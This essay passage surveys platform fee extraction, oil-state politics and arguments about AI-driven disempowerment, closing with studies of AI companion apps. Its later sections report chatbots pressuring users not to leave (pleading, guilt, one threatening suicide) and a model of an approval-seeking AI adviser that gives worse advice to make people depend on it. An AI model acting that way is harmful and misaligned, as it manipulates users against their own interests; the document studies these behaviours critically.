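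People can weaken a platform's hold by using several platforms at once, but the effect depends on which side of the market does so. If each shopper visits only one site, a seller who lists on five sites can still reach each shopper through only one of them, so each site can charge sellers heavily for access to its shoppers. If shoppers compare sites, a seller can drop an expensive one and keep most of its customers.

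The writer Cory Doctorow made a bleaker claim in *Tiktok's enshittification* (Pluralistic, January 2023): platforms are first good to their users, then abuse them to benefit business customers, then abuse those customers to take the value for themselves, and then die. Doctorow called this process "enshittification" and thought it seemed inevitable. *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024) restates the stages and places the turning point when users are locked in.

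If this is right, a platform's share rises after lock-in and the platform eventually collapses. But even the rise in share isn't guaranteed in theory. *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization* (2026) models a platform that also profits by sending its users to its other businesses. In some ranges of market share, each additional user becomes more valuable as the platform grows, which gives the platform reason to subsidise users more. Such a platform may keep its best-known fee low and make its money elsewhere.

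### Uber's share of the fare

Uber used to take a fixed share of each British fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The formula uses the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

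Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this with data protection law, which lets people demand the records a company holds about them. The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and collected data from 258 drivers on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They matched fares to driver payments by their timestamps.

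After the change, Uber's average cut was still 25%, but its cut from the median driver had risen to 29%. It took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others because the fare did not cover the driver's pay. Uber also tended to take a larger share of more expensive trips, so it could collect more money without raising its average rate. For example, taking 25% of both a £10 fare and a £40 fare brings in £12.50. Taking 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare brings in £17, though the average rate is still 25%.

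After paying drivers, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips in 2020–22 and £11.70 in 2023–24, an increase of 38%. Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting these sums for inflation. British prices rose by about a fifth or more between the two periods, so the real increase was probably much smaller.

The hourly pay figures are adjusted for inflation and use two definitions of working time. One follows an employment tribunal in counting all the time a driver is logged in and available, while the other follows Uber in counting only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. Neither figure subtracts drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

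| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The gap between the two changes suggests that drivers lost more from waiting than from lower pay for driving. Dividing one measure by the other shows that they spent about 60% of their logged-in time driving before the change and 53% afterwards. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

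The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed during the same period. The drivers in the study were volunteers and may have had more grievances than most of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. The records also lack usable fares for the year just before the pricing change.

Uber rejected the findings (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop*, 2025). Uber had already said that very high cuts are "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. It calculates that share differently, leaving out passenger discounts and charges such as road tolls. Its claim about the average fits the Oxford result, but Uber can keep more of the money even if its average percentage is stable, as the £10 and £40 fares show.

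Other estimates of Uber's share are higher. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that helps American labour organisers collect drivers' records. In data from 45 drivers and 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024, passengers paid $24.71 on average and Uber kept $7.44, or 30%. Worker Info Exchange estimated that Uber's worldwide share rose from 20% in 2021 to 30% in 2024, according to the Morning Star. Both sets of figures come from groups on the drivers' side. A later report by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, is not an independent check on the Oxford study because it draws on that study, which it calls the most comprehensive British evidence on dynamic pay.

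### Needing drivers without needing any one driver

Uber could not operate in Britain without drivers, but it doesn't pay them to wait. One driver told the Oxford researchers that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once, however little work there is.

Suppose passengers in a town need 60 hours of driving every hour, and drivers earn £30 for each hour they drive. If 100 drivers are logged in, they average £18 an hour. If another 20 join, the average falls to £15. Uber collects the same fares as before, and passengers get their cars sooner.

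A driver who quits in protest slightly raises the average for everyone else and costs Uber almost nothing. More than 60 of the 120 drivers would have to leave before any trips went undone. Uber therefore depends completely on the drivers as a group (condition 1) but can replace any one of them at once (condition 5). A single publisher facing an AI company is in roughly the same position as one of these drivers.

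The drivers could get around this by leaving together, but that is hard because those who keep working earn more when others leave. If 70 of the 120 log off, the remaining 50 are busy for the whole hour and earn £30 each instead of £15. Binns and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on ordinary days, when drivers accepted badly paid trips because they feared that someone else would take them. One driver said they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

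### Apple's commission

Doctorow's sequence does not fit Apple well, because the App Store was never cheap for large developers. Apple took 30% of most digital sales when the store opened in 2008 and kept that standard rate for years, though it later halved the rate for small developers. When Epic Games added its own payment system to *Fortnite* in 2020, Apple removed the popular game instead of cutting the standard rate to keep it. American iPhone owners could not get the game from the App Store again until 2025.

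Epic also sued, and in 2021 a US court ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to payment pages outside their apps. Apple allowed this but charged a 27% commission on those purchases. Developers also had to pay a payment processor, usually a few per cent, so leaving Apple's system saved them almost nothing. In 2025 the court held Apple in contempt and barred the commission.

Apple currently takes nothing from these American purchases, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). That could change after the Supreme Court hears Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that Apple has proposed a 15% commission instead. Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that 32 states, Spotify and Microsoft are among those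 asking the Court to uphold the contempt ruling.

Apple cut its standard rate in the European Union from 30% to 26% in October 2026. It announced the new rates, shown in the table, after talks with the European Commission settled a dispute over its terms (Apple, 2026). The reduced rates cover most developers, including those in Apple's programme for small businesses.

| How the customer buys | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
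|---|---|---|
| Apple's own payment system | 26% | 15% |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| A link from the app to a website | 15% | 10% |
| In an app from outside the App Store | 5% | 5% |

A developer who leaves the App Store entirely still owes Apple 5% of digital sales. Epic says the new fees break the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle* (2026). In *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026), Australia's Federal Court issued injunctions in October 2026 requiring Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, because Apple had misused its market power.

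Courts and regulators brought about the recent fee cuts. Developers had wanted to leave Apple's payment system long before, but Apple could keep charging them until the law gave them another way to sell to iPhone owners.

### Amazon's fees

Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* reports that Amazon's commission on each sale, typically 15%, had stayed the same for over a decade, while sellers paid more for other services. In a sample of sellers' accounts, storage and delivery by Amazon took another 20–35% of revenue, and advertising on the site took up to 15%. Amazon's total share had passed 50%, up from 40% five years earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the same research firm put it at a third in 2016.

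These totals overstate Amazon's extraction rate, because much of the money pays for warehouses and vans, and sellers would have to pay someone to deliver their goods anyway. But sellers can't easily refuse Amazon's delivery and advertising services. Marketplace Pulse notes that few sellers succeed without the delivery service and advertisements fill most of the best space on the page.

Amazon's delivery fees are still rising in the United States. Amazon kept them unchanged in 2025, raised them by an average of 8 cents a unit in 2026, and added a 3.5% fuel and logistics surcharge that April. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon sellers face average $0.19 FBA fee rise from January 15, 2027*, reports that the fees will rise by another 19 cents on average, about 0.8% of the average item's price, and that the surcharge will remain. Fees for some bulky goods will fall. In one of Amazon's examples, the fee for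 a 65-inch television drops from $48.57 to $36.55.

Sellers may also be paying charges they cannot see. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising auctions (Morton, 2026, *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*). Amazon had told sellers that these were second-price auctions, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon secretly added more than $20 billion in surcharges.

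Amazon (2026) denies misleading anyone. It says that the average cost of a click on its main search advertisements, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and that advertisers set their bids by results rather than by descriptions of the auction. Sellers get better feedback than slot machine players, since they can see how many sales their advertising brings. But they can't tell whether a rival's bid or Amazon itself made a click more expensive. A flat price also doesn't rule out a surcharge, since the price might otherwise have fallen.

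Amazon thus fits the first half of Doctorow's account fairly well, but the death he predicted has not followed. The increases came through delivery and advertising. Modern Retail (2026) reports that Amazon's income from services to sellers, including advertising, grew by 11% in 2025 to $172 billion.

### Which threats to leave lowered a rate

Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* estimates that the number of active American sellers on Amazon fell from 584,000 in January 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, partly because of higher fees. Amazon announced the 19-cent increase anyway. It could withstand losing most of these sellers, because fewer than 8,000 now make half of the sales by outside sellers on its American site.

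The remaining sellers complain but mostly stay. In a survey of 181 merchants, Marketplace Pulse found that only 24% of those most frustrated with fees were reducing Amazon's share of their revenue, while 42% were increasing it. Amazon says some of the firm's findings are inaccurate but has not said which. Leaving is difficult because Amazon handles about 70% of American sales through online marketplaces, and Walmart, the obvious alternative, is far smaller.

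An organised threat had slightly more effect. In April 2026 Amazon planned to start taking some sellers' advertising costs directly out of their sales income, which would have ended the weeks of credit they got by paying with a card. Members of Million Dollar Sellers, a private group of about 800 merchants, called for a one-day advertising boycott. Modern Retail's *Amazon hits pause on controversial change to its advertising payment system* (2026) reports that the day before the boycott was due, Amazon postponed the change until August.

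The boycott would have cost Amazon little. Marketplace Pulse calculated that if 1,000 sellers, each with $10 million in annual revenue, had stopped advertising for a day, Amazon would have lost about $3 million, less than 2% of its daily advertising income. The firm thinks Amazon was more worried about how a fight with sellers would look during a government antitrust case. Sellers won a delay to a payment rule, but the delivery fees and the surcharge stayed.

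In Europe, by contrast, Amazon cut fees by an average of €0.17 a unit for 2026. It lowered its commission from 15% to 10% on clothes costing €15 to €20, and to 5% on cheaper clothes, from 7% according to Reuters or 8% according to Amazon. Reid (2025) describes the cuts as a response to Shein and Temu, two Chinese-founded competitors that sell very cheap goods, in *Amazon cuts seller fees in Europe in Shein, Temu price war*. Shein was charging sellers in the EU a 10% commission, and nothing for a new seller's first 30 days.

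Amazon instead attributes the cuts to its own lower costs. That is a plausible reason for the cuts it made to parcel fees at the same time, and it also reduced commissions on groceries and pet food, which Shein is not known for selling. But cheaper delivery does not explain the lower commission on cheap clothes, because sellers pay for delivery separately. Amazon also raised its average American delivery fee for the same year. Competition from Shein and Temu therefore probably explains much of the cut in clothing commissions.

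Shein could put pressure on Amazon because it already had its own shoppers, so a clothing seller who moved there would still have customers. An American seller who leaves Amazon for Walmart loses most of their customers. App developers had even less choice, because few iPhone owners carry a second phone and Apple decided which app stores could operate on iPhones.

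## Oil states and the claim of an intelligence curse

All the takers described so far needed the people they took from, even if they could replace any one of them. A ruler whose income comes from oil may need very few people. Foreign engineers can run the wells, foreign customers pay for the oil, and the money goes straight to the treasury. Oil states show what can happen when condition 1 fails and the powerful get their income from something other than the population. Some writers expect AI to put many governments and companies in a similar position.

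### Governments that live on rent

An economic rent is income beyond what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Under his definition, the rent goes directly to the state, and only a few people help produce it while the rest distribute or spend it.

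The theory draws on the history of England and France, where kings who wanted more tax had to bargain with subjects who demanded representation in return. A ruler with oil money does not need to bargain for taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) lists other ways oil might protect a ruler. The money can buy supporters, keep independent organisations from forming and pay for security forces. Oil can also make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that usually give workers bargaining power. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the argument about tax, because heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

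The main danger for people in an oil state is neglect. The road that was worth $100 to Olson's settled bandit, who took a third of all income, is worth only $6 to a ruler who taxes at 2%. A low extraction rate doesn't show that people are doing well, because subjects who keep 98% of what they earn may still earn very little.

However, oil alone doesn't explain why the ruler would tax so lightly. In the one-period model, the tax rate that raises the most money is the same whether or not the taker has another income. A purely greedy ruler would take both the oil money and the taxes, and would still want productive taxpayers. Neglect makes sense only if taxing people has drawbacks, such as having to pay collectors, risk a revolt or share power. Oil income lets a ruler avoid these drawbacks, which a poorer ruler may have to accept.

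### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion, earlier government and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Exports of food and other crops, whose production employs many more people, had no such effect. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from personal and company taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, so low taxation may explain part of it.

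According to a footnote in the same article, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test, which removes lasting differences between countries by comparing each country only with itself over time. This is a serious weakness, because countries with oil might have been less democratic for reasons that had nothing to do with oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in fixed-effects tests on a larger set of countries.

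Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo's country histories had no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states became much more so. Andersen and Ross also argued that data from most of the two centuries could not be used to test the theory, because foreign companies kept most of poorer countries' oil profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, these takeovers raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

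Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil a year per person, and five times as often as those producing at least $500. The difference also appeared in fixed-effects tests, but its estimated size depends on the year in which oil's effect is assumed to have changed. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person, approximately, lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point on a 100-point scale if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

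This timing is what we would expect if condition 1 failed. Many of these countries had been producing oil for years, but their rulers became independent of taxpayers only when they gained control of the oil money. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that the takeovers caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each takeover happened.

Other political scientists are still sceptical. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, point out that lists of countries include only those that survived as states, and that oil may have affected which ones did. Suppose oil saved a small monarchy from being absorbed by a larger neighbour. The list would then contain an extra oil-rich monarchy, even if oil had never helped a king resist demands for democracy. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that researchers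 still disagree about whether there is a general curse, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

More recent studies use oil wealth that politicians could not have influenced. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil can form. Cassidy found that oil production holds back democracy, weakens the state's ability to tax and increases corruption, but also raises average income. He found no sign that it led to more civil conflict, coup attempts or political purges. This method accounts for the possibility that dictators drill more, but not for survivorship, since a basin may also affect which states survive.

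Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compare municipalities within Brazil rather than countries. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among its municipalities by a formula based on location, population and the oil price, so mayors can't affect how much their municipalities get. Bhavnani and colleagues followed 939 municipalities through four elections from 2000 to 2012 and measured the strength of local institutions by how much tax each municipality had collected in 2000, relative to the size of its economy.

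In municipalities that collected little tax, a typical increase in royalties made mayors who ran for re-election about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win. It had no clear effect where tax revenue was high. Mayors in the low-tax municipalities hired more public employees and spent more on administration and their own campaigns, which looks like buying support.

Bhavnani and colleagues conclude that strong institutions prevent the curse. But their measure of institutions, local tax collection, is also close to a measure of dependence, since a municipality that collects a lot of tax still needs its taxpayers. So the result might show that institutions restrain mayors, or that the need for tax does. Bhavnani and colleagues got a similar result when they counted the local councils that oversee services such as schools and policing, which favours the first explanation. But they warn that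 the royalties may have affected the councils too.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway was a stable democracy with honest courts, a competent civil service and a free press well before it found oil in the late 1960s. It was also fairly rich. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whom Bhavnani and colleagues quote, noted that its government "felt no strong need for a qualitatively new revenue base". Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund that was worth more than $300,000 per citizen by 2025.

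Norway is a weaker test of condition 1 than it seems, because its government still needs its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about AI, puts oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Most of Norway's state revenue therefore comes from an ordinary economy where people work and pay tax.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule for decades took power, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines anywhere. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

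Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Oman's Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. His father had received oil money for about three years but had spent little of it on the population. Qaboos fought the rebels and also built schools and clinics to win people over. When oil money arrived in Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, its president faced plots within the elite but no comparable mass movement. Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea statistically across oil-rich and oil-poor countries, and argue that the threat of subversion gives oil rulers a reason to share their wealth widely.

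If they are right, Qaboos did need ordinary Omanis not to join the rebels. A ruler with oil can do without people's work but still needs them to stay peaceful. Omanis' survival and welfare improved enormously after 1970, but they gained much less freedom, since the sultan kept the power to make and unmake laws.

### Migrant workers in the Gulf

Oil money also pays for buildings, roads and domestic help, and Gulf states hire foreigners to provide them. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do nearly all the work in private companies. Many come from South Asia and East Africa. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. In the strictest form of the system, the worker may not change jobs or leave without that employer's permission.

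Gulf citizens get secure government jobs, free health care and subsidised housing, while many migrants live in crowded dormitories and some go months without pay. Yet migrants produce much more of what the country uses, so they should be doing better than citizens if dependence secured good treatment. The Gulf economies could not run without migrants as a group (condition 1), but employers can easily replace any one of them from abroad (condition 5). Governments also have little to fear from migrants, because they can deport any who strike.

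Debt makes it harder for migrant workers to leave. Suppose a worker borrows $2,000 to pay a recruiter and then earns $300 a month instead of $100 at home. The worker must stay ten months to break even, or 20 if the employer cuts the wage to $200. Most migrants still expect to be better off than at home, and the money they send back supports many families. But this gain does not show that the terms are fair, just as the hiker's gain from buying water for $1,000 does not show that the price is fair.

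In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and it introduced a minimum wage soon afterwards. Trade unions and human rights groups had criticised it heavily since it won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup. The country had needed builders just as much before the criticism began.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine predict that AI will do to most countries what oil did to badly governed ones, an effect they call the intelligence curse. Their argument has four steps.

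1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior people, until few or no human employees are left.
2. Governments and companies come to earn their money from AI and from things it needs, such as land, energy and computer chips.
3. Schools, health care and other investments in people no longer bring a return in taxes or profits, so the powerful cut them.
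4. People without wages have little money or bargaining power with which to resist.

Businesses would lose many customers as wages disappeared, but Drago and Laine argue that this wouldn't necessarily give them a reason to keep people employed, because companies could trade with each other and with the very rich, whose plans might include settling Mars. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would treat a rise towards the share that Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil as a sign that the curse had begun.

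They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, for two reasons. A ruler with oil still needs human soldiers and officials, while AI might eventually replace them as well. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this, and has loosened restrictions on women at the same time. A government funded by AI would have no reason to prepare for a future that depended on its people.

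*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Governments built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly make what people want. If AI did the work, people would lose some of the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate control would weaken too.

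None of this requires an AI to seek power. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Culture is at risk too. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers to survive, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep such ideologies going without people. Kulveit and colleagues also think each change would make the others harder to stop, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

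Drago and Laine mostly worry that a small group of people will hold all the power, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this group could lose control as it came to rely on decisions it could no longer understand or check. In milder versions of their scenario, people are rich but have little influence, while in the worst they cannot afford food or land.

Both arguments may overstate how much the need for labour protects people. That need gave Caribbean planters and the Congo rubber companies a reason to use force, and it has protected people mainly where they could refuse to work or go elsewhere. A government that no longer needed workers would lose one reason to educate people and one reason to coerce them. People would lose the most in democracies, where workers can strike, quit and organise.

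### Objections and replies

People do not need a job to vote. Pensioners earn no wages and cost governments a lot of money, yet politicians compete for their support. People who had lost their jobs to AI would have a strong reason to vote for taxes on AI companies, and they might be a large majority.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but constrain governments much less. Governments have to take voters seriously partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders and large protests are hard to put down. AI could do the work of officials and soldiers without refusing orders, and could help the police stop protests before they grew. People who lived on state payments would also depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Pensioners are in a different position because the state needs taxes from workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves.

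Institutions that already work well may also survive a windfall. Norway's did, and so did those of Botswana, which topped Ross's list of countries most reliant on non-fuel minerals. Botswana had held its first democratic elections before it found diamonds, and in 2024 its governing party accepted defeat after 58 years in power. Andersen and Ross note that oil seems to keep dictatorships from becoming democracies but not, on average, to make democracies less democratic. The evidence from oil therefore supports Drago and Laine better on dictatorships than on the decline of established democracies.

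Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but think few countries have institutions as strong as Norway's. Their better reply is that oil has never tested institutions as severely as AI could. Norway and Botswana still needed human workers, soldiers and judges, and AI might replace all three. It is unclear how far Norway's success applies to a country that needed none of them.

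Ordinary people could also own part of the new wealth, through shares, pensions or a public fund. Norway's fund shows how large a public fund might have to be. Withdrawing 3% a year from a fund worth $300,000 per person would give each person $9,000, well short of a Norwegian wage. AI might make such funds grow much faster, but many people own no shares, and most countries have no comparable fund. Owners also rely on courts and governments to protect their property, so broad ownership would still depend on political institutions. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might become richer through ownership while losing control over what the economy is for.

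Some jobs might remain because people want a human to do them. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have no economic reason to fund the school. Their reply works only if parents have neither the money to pay for the school themselves nor the votes to make the government pay. If they keep either, some human jobs will survive.

A different objection is that Oman's rulers shared their wealth with people whose work they barely needed. Drago and Laine reply that the incentive to neglect people remains, that a ruler who gives under threat can later stop, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat. Oman's welfare state has lasted for more than 50 years, which counts against the idea that such generosity is always fragile. The point about surveillance and drones is stronger, because if Qaboos built clinics out of fear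 of a rebellion, a ruler with nothing to fear might not have built them.

AI might make supporting people so cheap that a state would need little motive to do it. Suppose a country produces $80,000 a year per person and supporting each person costs $20,000, or 25% of output. If AI raised output tenfold and living costs stayed the same, that support would take only 2.5%. Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxed AI to support its people would fall behind its rivals, but the disadvantage would be much smaller at 2.5% than at 25%. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If that made living five times as expensive, the same support would take 12.5% of output, and anyone living on a fixed income of $20,000 could afford only a fifth of what they needed.

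## AI companies and the people they need now

The intelligence curse is a prediction. AI companies still need people as users, as writers whose text trains the models, and as workers who write and grade examples. The takers in this section are companies run by people, so their conduct shows what a business can gain by treating people in certain ways, but not what an AI acting for itself would want.

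### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when people use them longer, just as slot machine makers gain when people play longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

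The researchers tested six popular apps, using the AI model GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app and judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
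| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, so its result fits the idea that the profit motive matters, though one app can't prove it. Users create the characters on some of the other apps, so the companies may not have planned every manipulative line.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

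| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

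The restraint argument works for some of these replies. A company that wants its users back next month has a reason to stop its chatbot from begging or grabbing. But it has no reason to drop the teaser in the second row, which kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. People stayed out of curiosity after the teaser and partly out of anger after the more forceful replies, not because they enjoyed it. Among 250 people who sent another message after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

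These ratings are only stated intentions after a single exchange, and a teaser that appeared every night might become annoying. But the apps also used the lines that seemed to put people off. Pleas of neglect appeared in about a fifth of the manipulative replies, and pretended restraint in about an eighth. The companies may simply be impatient. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps lose users quickly, and a company loses less by annoying people who would soon have left anyway.

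Money trouble can also make a company think more short-term. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Nothing suggests that users had left in protest. In December 2026 the company announced a buyer for its consumer platform, for over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

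More recent studies have found similar tactics elsewhere. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps in November 2025 and recorded 276 design features that served the company against the user's interests, though they disagreed about 23. Examples include unclear instructions for cancelling a subscription and a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. When a researcher told the Nomi chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

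For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the chatbot's farewell made her doubt the decision. The study is too small to show how common such experiences are. Also, another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

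A randomised trial gives better evidence on whether people benefit from this kind of companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions seek a relationship and others avoid one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points.

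Over the month, people grew sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. They also felt less understood, and the researchers found no clear benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing, while stronger ones put people off, so a company has a commercial reason not to make its chatbot too clingy. But attachment also peaked at a moderate level, so a company that held back for this reason would still leave users about as attached as any version could make them.

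Attachment makes leaving harder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. But people may differ widely. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Many users may find leaving only a little awkward.

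### An adviser that gains from reliance

A teaser keeps someone for only another minute or two. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) asks when an AI would gain by making someone rely on it over a whole relationship. In the paper's model, the AI can only give advice, which the person is always free to ignore. Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice.

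In each round, the adviser either gives its most helpful answer or sends a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. Its reward is the person's approval, which is higher when they rely on it more because they question its answers less:

approval = quality of the message + *g* × reliance

In Oberman's worked example, *g* is 1, and a reliance-building message costs the adviser 0.1 of approval in the current round. It also moves the person 1% of the remaining way towards complete reliance. Someone who starts with no reliance therefore moves to 0.01, which earns the adviser an extra 0.01 of approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, sending this message at the start of a session of *n* rounds is worth

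0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(*n* − 1))

This is about 0.097 in a 15-round session, slightly less than the cost of 0.1, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session. Messages sent later in the session gain less because fewer rounds remain. So if reliance returns to zero after every session, the best strategy never builds reliance in 15 rounds but does in 16.

If the relationship never resets, the adviser gains by building reliance at any discount factor above about 0.91. At 0.95, it keeps building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. At 0.99, it continues until they follow it about 90% of the time. The person in the example would always choose a hard but worthwhile task if left alone. The adviser steers them towards an easier one, so relying on it more means they do less of the worthwhile work.

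Oberman's adviser gets more approval later by making the person more dependent now, so a longer future gives it more reason to do harm. Patience had the opposite effect on the FDLR, an armed group in eastern Congo, which seldom pillaged the villages it expected to keep taxing.

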